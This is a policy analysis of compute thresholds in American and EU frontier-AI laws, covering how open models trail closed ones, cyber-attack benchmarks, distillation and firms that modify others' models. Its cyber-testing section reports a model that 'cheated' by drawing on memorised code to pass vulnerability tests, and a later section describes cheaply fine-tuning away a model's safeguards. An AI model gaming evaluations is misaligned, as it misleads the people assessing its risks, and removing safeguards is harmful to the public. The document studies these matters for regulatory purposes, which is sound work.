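Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could issue regulations to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The next paragraph of the bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Meeting this standard could require lowering a threshold, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to do that.

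Suppose that in 2027 a developer needs 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train a model that gives expert help with a weapon, and that better methods halve that number every year.

| Year | Compute needed for the dangerous capability | Covered at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2028 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| 2029 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| 2030 | 2 × 10^25 | No |

The threshold would have to fall to about a fifth of its original level by 2030 to cover these models. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years under the bill, which requires only a published decision on "whether an increase is warranted". An official who thought the threshold was already too high could leave it unchanged and ask Congress to act, but Congress took three years to act on the nonbank banks.

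Better algorithms are a poor reason to *raise* the compute threshold under the bill's standard. If a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, models just above 10^26 operations become more dangerous over time, unless defences improve faster. A good case for an increase would need another basis, such as evidence that legislators had overestimated the risk from these models. Cheaper computing would bring more developers over the threshold without making any of them safer, though the bill lets the Under Secretary consider the effect on them.

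A one-way power makes more sense for the financial thresholds. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so an unchanged threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. But if the cost of training a dangerous model falls faster than general prices rise, a threshold meant to track risk should fall too.

The restriction does help small companies plan, because a developer below the thresholds would know that no regulator could bring it under the law by changing them. Some legislators may also distrust an agency that can widen its own jurisdiction. But Congress could have addressed that concern by setting a floor for reductions, such as 10^25 operations, or by giving itself time to reject a reduction, much as the European Parliament can.

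An increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 5 × 10^26 and a new training method then made models at 3 × 10^26 dangerous, the Under Secretary would naturally want to repeal the increase. A court might well allow this, because an agency that can make a regulation can usually repeal it. But a developer would argue that the bill permits only increases, and that going from 5 × 10^26 back to 10^26 is a reduction. Even if the court allowed the repeal, the regulator could not set the threshold below the statute's 10^26.

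The July bill would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state that discovered a dangerous model below the federal threshold might therefore have been unable to extend those duties to the model's developer. Representative Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than federal law, which makes the one-way power less serious if it is still in the bill.

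Even if a regulator has full power to lower the threshold, reducing it from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25 operations to cover one dangerous model could also bring in many harmless ones. The European Commission can avoid this by designating the one model without changing the threshold. But it must first learn that the model is dangerous, and a provider below the threshold has little reason to help it find out.

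## How closely systems below the thresholds match those above

Critics of compute thresholds argue that developers the law doesn't cover build models about as capable as those of developers it does. Because the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose their training compute, researchers have tested this indirectly by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing models below and above the threshold, since a closed model can fall below 10^26 operations and an open one can exceed it. But the leading open models of 2025 and early 2026 for which Epoch AI gives a figure were trained with about 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's systemic-risk line.

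### o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1

When President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, companies improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that these runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track.

In September 2024, OpenAI weakened the link between the size of a training run and the model's ability by releasing o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Both were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, o1-mini gets 136.6. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released seven months later, gets 137.6.

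According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone could test the model's performance.

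Caputo expected that if reasoning replaced pre-training as the main source of progress, many more companies would build frontier models and thresholds would not cover them. The state laws now count the computing used for reinforcement learning, which partly meets this objection, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning did speed up progress, with the best score on Epoch's index rising by about 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But fewer new competitors have appeared than Caputo expected, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was narrowest around the release of R1.

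### Compute estimates for named models

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

Alibaba released the reasoning version in July 2025, about two weeks after xAI released Grok 4. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, gives about 5.9 × 10^24, close to Epoch's figure.

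| Model | Release | Training compute (Epoch's estimate) | Capabilities index | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |

Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored 1.6 points higher. Epoch's margin of error for each model is about ten points wide, so the two are effectively tied. This comparison is the critics' strongest example, but it relies on a speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute, and Grok 4 may have used that compute unusually inefficiently.

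If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5, outperformed Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute and fell below the American compute threshold. OpenAI is probably still a frontier developer because of another model, but a threshold that misses a company's flagship does not track capability very closely.

Kimi K2.5 looks weaker beside models released around the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the month before, scored 153.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the month after, scored 155.3. Epoch gives no compute figure for either.

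*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. If K3 uses about 3 percent of its parameters per token, as K2.5 does, and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the estimate would have to be six times larger to reach the American threshold. K3 is probably over the EU's threshold and under California's.

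### The lag in months

Most researchers express the gap between open and closed models as time, by finding when a closed model first did as well as a given open model. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months for January to May 2026.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open models, found a shorter lag. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude that was 64 days old when the K3.1 weights came out. The equivalent lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures measure the lag at each open model's release, when it is shortest. By 3 December, the Claude score that K3.1 Pro had matched was 93 days old, and Anthropic had released a better model.

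Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate that China's open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's.

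The lag roughly doubles on tests that developers cannot see in advance. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, included private tests and estimated the lag at eight months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. But V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

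Public benchmark questions can leak into training data, and developers can choose which results to publish. Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped one science test from its index for this reason in September and gave private tests more weight. The figures of two to four months therefore probably understate how far open models lag, at least on unfamiliar work.

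### Tests of hacking ability

A frontier law targets particular dangers, and a general index can hide large differences in them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The table compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
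| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The models scored nearly the same in the first two rows, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high in the last.

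Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber gap between open and closed models in two ways. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated corporate networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

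Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell well short of the leaders. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

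That gap narrowed within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On this test, the open model was about four months behind Mythos Preview, one of the two models that had produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making people worry about open ones. The success rate it found for Mythos Preview, about 14 percent, is also far below the 49 percent that the two institutes reported for the leading models, so the tests must have differed in some important way.

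Other results for GLM-5.3 are mixed. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 realistic attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that researchers examined. Closed models also do this, and it means that even specialised cyber tests can overstate what a model could do with unfamiliar software. Z.ai reported that its model beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's October estimate, which combines several cyber tests, put GLM-5.3 six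 to seven months behind.

GLM-5.3 is almost certainly below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on about 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. If the later versions kept that size, the rest of their training would have had to use more than 13 times as much compute as pre-training to reach the threshold. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so it would also fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

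There is much less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so its finding is weak evidence of how useful they would be. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results.

### How fast the required compute falls

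*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. The compute needed to reach that capability falls to the EU's threshold of 10^25 after log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings. The last column counts from September 2025, when California enacted SB 53.

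| Requirement halves every | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | February 2027 |
| 8 months | 27 months | December 2027 |
| 14 months | 47 months | August 2029 |

The compute needed for a capability falls below the American threshold sooner. At the middle rate, a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 operations drops below the 10^26 threshold after about 19 months.

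The estimate predates reasoning models, and the current rate may be faster. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored 4.3 points higher on Epoch's index than the company's May 2025 version of R1, with about the same training compute (4.2 against 4.0 × 10^24 operations). That gain is more than half of the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training.

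The compute needed to match a given model appears to fall even faster in comparisons between companies, but these are less reliable. R1's May version matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every month. More likely, DeepSeek did more to save compute than Anthropic did because it had fewer chips.

The cost of *running* a capable model falls too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. The largest open models need much more hardware. Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. But attackers can rent hardware they don't own. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for Firefox into working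 attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Extra computing time and distillation

A developer or user can also get more from a finished model by letting it work for longer. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at first succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. In the same data, the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so the bigger budget gave a gain equal to about ten months of progress.

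Repeated attempts help covered models as much as uncovered ones, so they narrow the gap only if the weaker model gets the larger budget. The weaker model can get many more attempts if it is cheaper. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the same money, and may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate on that network is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give it about a 65 percent chance of finishing at least once. Repetition doesn't help a model that has no chance of success, however, and V4 Pro did worse on the network than a mid-range Claude model released seven months before it.

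Distillation can greatly reduce the training a model needs. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of teaching a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. The model scored 47 percent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that came mostly from R1, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass over them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the model.

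It is unclear how much distillation contributed to the latest open models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results on exploits fit the accusation. That is plausible, since a model cannot learn to write exploits from the outputs of a model that refuses to write them, but neither government institute drew this conclusion. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled" and probably better on benchmarks than in practice. His median guess was that it was six months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, credits Moonshot mainly with scaling up known methods.

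### Whether compute still picks out the leaders

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding improvements that need little extra training. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. The size difference slightly exaggerates her point. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but it took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained Llama on far more text.

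In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models to test. A filter set at 10^26 operations would not have selected GLM-5.3.

The 2026 results give some support to defenders of compute thresholds, because more compute still seems to produce more capability. AISI has found closed models ahead of open ones in every round of its cyber tests since 2023. Kimi K3, which came closer to the frontier than most open models had, was also by far the largest of them. If the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 operations is about right, Moonshot used nearly three times as much compute for K3 as for K2.5.

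But this is evidence for a general relationship between compute and capability, not for a threshold at 10^26. Testing the threshold would require compute figures for the current leading models, and Epoch's data have none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro. In the one recent comparison that can be made, between Grok 4 and GPT-5, the model trained with more compute is the less capable one.

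Hooker suggested replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, for example by covering the recent models that used the most compute. Such a rule would keep covering the leading models as developers scaled up, but it would drop each model once enough larger ones had appeared. GLM-5.3 would still fall outside the rule because it used well under a tenth of the compute of the largest known models.

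## Firms that build on another developer's model

Compute thresholds work best when the company that offers a model has also done all the training. Many AI companies instead start from another developer's finished model. They can usually improve it with far less computing than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch.

The most direct way for a firm to build on another developer's model is to train it further. The firm downloads open weights, or gets access to them by contract, then continues pre-training on new text or applies reinforcement learning to the tasks its customers care about. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A firm can also combine models, for example by averaging the weights of two versions of the same base model, which takes almost no computing. Or it can leave the weights unchanged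 and build software around the model, such as a web browser, a place to run code, and a program that checks the results and tries again.

Software of this kind adds nothing to a model's training compute, so it cannot bring a firm under the American laws. The EU's AI Act separates models from the systems built on them. A firm that only adds software provides a system, and its duties depend largely on how that system is used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that new obligations can apply when someone repurposes a system for a high-risk area, but that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is hard to determine.

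Merging models can produce one whose total compute exceeds a legal threshold, even if the firm that merges them does almost no computing itself. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and two firms each fine-tune a copy with another 6 × 10^24. Each version totals 9.6 × 10^25, just below the American threshold of 10^26. If a third firm averages the two, the resulting model has 1.02 × 10^26 operations behind it, counting the shared base once. A law with a compute threshold therefore has to specify whose computing counts.

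### The European one-third rule

The AI Act's preamble recognises that developers may modify a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider with its own duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

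For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification threshold is 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For this model, that is one third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because the model exceeds that threshold.

| Compute used for the modification | Share of the original | Provider, if it knows the original figure? | Provider, if it cannot know or estimate it? |
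|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3% | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A firm can therefore become a provider because it does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The effect is larger for models without systemic risk, where the fallback threshold is one third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the ordinary threshold would be 3 × 10^24, about 90 times higher, so modifiers have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

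The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If a model has N parameters, its developer trained it on D tokens and the modifier adds d tokens, the standard formula gives a share of:

6Nd ÷ 6ND = d ÷ D

The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary training the rule covers a modifier that used more than a third as much data as the original developer. This treats small and large models alike, but it exempts very large modifications of the largest models. A firm could use 10^26 operations to modify a model that took 5 × 10^26 and remain below the line, even though that is more compute than most leading open-weight models took in total.

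Few firms meet the criterion today, and the Commission calls it primarily forward-looking. A firm that meets it by modifying a model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change those risks.

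Under these guidelines, the original provider's later training never creates a new model. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. If the provider of the 3 × 10^25 model adds 2 × 10^25 operations, it still has the same model, but another firm that adds the same amount becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick confirms that the compute test applies only to downstream actors. The original provider gains little from this, since a provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its lifecycle.

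It can be unclear which firm modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the weights, the Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Successive modifications by different firms are also difficult to judge. If three firms in turn each add 9 × 10^24 operations to the 3 × 10^25 model, together they add 90 percent of the original compute, but none passes the one-third threshold. The Commission could still find a significant change, because the criterion is only indicative.

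### Whose compute counts under SB 53

SB 53 has no specific rule for firms that modify another developer's model, so their position depends on two definitions read together. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier model's compute includes the compute used for the original training run and for any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

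Suppose a startup with $5 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. The result is a frontier model because its total of 3.01 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold of 10^26, but the startup itself used only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, concludes that the startup has no duties. On this view, even a company with more than $500 million in revenue can stay outside the act by licensing and customising someone else's base model. The post predicts that large companies will commonly do this and that California will then try to regulate them too. One reader asked in reply why the compute used in the original training run should not count for the firm doing the fine-tuning.

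Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also thinks the act seems to count the base model's compute. He worries that Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's Qwen models, might therefore become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Qwen3-235B was trained with roughly 4.8 × 10^24 operations, too few for this to happen, but a later version might use enough. If the base model's compute does not count, however, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Harvey, which makes legal tools, could offer models near the frontier with little oversight.

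The words "the person has used" favour the newsletter's reading. If an earlier developer's compute counted, anyone who had trained a frontier model would have "used" enough, and the words would matter only for training runs still in progress. The Legislature also told the California Department of Technology to recommend a definition that fits developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a description that barely fits the startup. Curl's reading has some support from the act's instruction to construe it liberally, and from the threshold for developers, which refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, and those include the original run. A court could accept either reading, but the startup probably has the better argument.

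Even on Curl's reading, the small startup would have only SB 53's lighter duties, without the civil penalties. The reading matters much more for a company above the revenue threshold, which would also have the heavier duties.

Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and leave out Airbnb, but it would require a definition of "substantial".

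New York copied California's wording, so the same question arises there. Illinois's shorter definition omits the words about the computing power a person has used, which gives a firm that modifies another developer's model a weaker defence. The July text of the federal *Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is similarly unclear. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but it is unclear whether the developer must have used that quantity itself.

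### New York's distillation clause

Distillation is harder to fit into these definitions than fine-tuning. A firm that trains its own model on a teacher's outputs has not modified the teacher, so the teacher is not obviously a "preceding foundation model" whose compute counts. New York's original RAISE Act was written to address this problem directly.

An early version of the New York bill defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the distillation clause but required the distilled model itself to have cost more than $5 million in compute.

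The clause covered less than it appeared to, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million training a teacher model and $8 million distilling it into a student. Both are frontier models, and the laboratory has duties for each. If an outside company spends the same $8 million distilling the same teacher, its student is also a frontier model, but the company has no duties. The clause therefore stopped large laboratories from leaving their small models out of their safety work, but it did not cover the outside companies whose distillation most worries American developers.

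The definition had other limits. It covered only "supervised learning", so a firm could argue that it excluded reinforcement learning in which a larger model scores the smaller one's answers. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause applied only to students of a model that had crossed the compute and cost thresholds, so it did not cover the student of a student.

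An amendment repealed the article that contained the distillation clause, and the replacement text from the New York State Senate does not mention distillation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

Curl thinks officials may need to count a teacher model's compute towards its student's total. Otherwise, he argues, a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model. This overstates the problem for a developer that trains its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations, because that training already makes it a frontier developer. It would not have to publish a transparency report on the student, but the act would still cover it. However, the act does not cover an outsider who distils another company's model.

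### Composer 2

The clearest documented case of a leading product built on another developer's model is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor's launch announcement did not name the underlying model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and the company then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot credited Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" (reinforcement learning) and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

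The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's internal coding test, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. Cursor chose the test, so the comparison may favor Composer 2. Cursor has a clear motive to build its own model, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which gives:

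Total: 4 × (5.8 × 10^24) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 operations

Cursor's share: 3 × (5.8 × 10^24) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

| Rule | Line | Result for Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier becomes a provider | One third of the base model's compute | Over the line by a factor of nine |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
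| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Not a frontier model |

The first result does not depend on Epoch's estimate, because it holds however much compute the base model took. If Robinson is right, Cursor used three times that amount, which is nine times one third of it.

The systemic-risk result is less certain. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the Kimi base, which implies only about 3 × 10^24 operations. The total for Composer 2 would then be 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and Cursor's own share would be below it. If the presumption applies, Cursor would have had to notify the Commission. It could still argue that its coding model is not general enough or does not match the most advanced models.

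In the United States, the dispute about SB 53's wording does not affect Composer 2. Even with the base model included, its total training compute would have to be more than four times larger to pass 10^26 operations. Moonshot has no duties for Kimi K2.5 under these laws either, so nobody has to publish a transparency report on the original or the modified version.

Cursor may soon exceed the American threshold. In May it released Composer 2.5, which still uses Kimi K2.5 as its base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the new model as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor also announced a larger model, to be developed with SpaceXAI using "10x more total compute". Ten times the total for Composer 2 would be about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, or 1.2 × 10^26 on the lower estimate, and either figure would make it a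 frontier model.

Cursor would probably also meet the revenue test. Its parent company, Anysphere, reached $2 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026, according to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Even at half that rate, its 2026 revenue would be well above $500 million, and it could be a large frontier developer in 2027.

Joint projects also raise the question of whose compute counts. If Cursor and SpaceXAI each supplied half of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each could argue under California's SB 53 that it had itself used only 6 × 10^25. That argument would be difficult in New York, where the definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's own definitions have no equivalent.

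### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The compute used to modify a model doesn't measure how much the model changed. Suppose someone fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on 10 million tokens of examples in which the model answers dangerous requests. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so this would take about 1.9 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of the one-third rule's threshold. If the training removed the model's safeguards, it would change the risk far more than a large amount of extra training on company accounts.

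*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, examines how to measure a change in a model's behaviour directly. One method compares how well the original and modified models perform across a range of abilities. Another compares their answers to individual questions. The study also considers proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification. It presents the approach as one possible part of a broader assessment, not as a complete legal test.

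The two direct methods, comparing scores and comparing answers, can give different results. If the original and modified models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but miss entirely different ones, their scores will be identical even though one is right and the other wrong on 60 questions. Comparing answers can instead exaggerate a change, because a modified model may reword thousands of answers without becoming any more dangerous. A regulator would need to know how much the original model's answers vary from one run to the next, and which differences matter for the risks the law covers.

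According to the European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025), this study and five related ones informed the guidelines. The Commission's underlying standard is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is close to a behavioural test. But the Commission kept compute as the practical criterion, presumably because a small firm can estimate its own compute more easily than it can test and compare two models.

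Like other tests of capability, a behavioural test comes too late to trigger duties during training. It seems more useful as a second check, which the Commission could use to examine a modified model that attracted attention even though the modification was small, particularly when the weights of both the original and modified models are public.

### Leaving duties with the original developer

A simpler approach is to hold the original developer responsible for whatever others make from its model. California's SB 1047 began this way. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that a firm building a derivative of an existing model had to do nothing, and all the requirements fell on the original developer. Legislators later added a limit. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25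 operations created a new covered model. Unlike the European threshold, this one did not rise with the size of the original model.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the original developer's responsibility could have limits, but strongly rejected ending it as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model. Otherwise, a developer could add safeguards that are trivial to undo, publish the weights and disclaim responsibility for what happened next. The original developer also decides whether to publish the weights. A regulator can more easily supervise a handful of such companies than thousands of modifiers, some of them anonymous.

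The objection is that a developer may know nothing about a modification. *Out of Control* raised the concern that SB 53 might require the original developer to update its transparency report after a third party substantially changed its model, and proposed a sentence to rule this out. The concern seems overstated, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and the original developer has not deployed the third party's version. The duty to report incidents is less clear. Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This implies that the original developer may sometimes still have to report.

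A developer can at least test for foreseeable modifications before release. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a frontier model, or use it to create another, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act does not expressly include this in its list of what a safety framework must contain. Such a requirement suits modifications that take few resources, like removing safeguards, because the original developer can try them itself.

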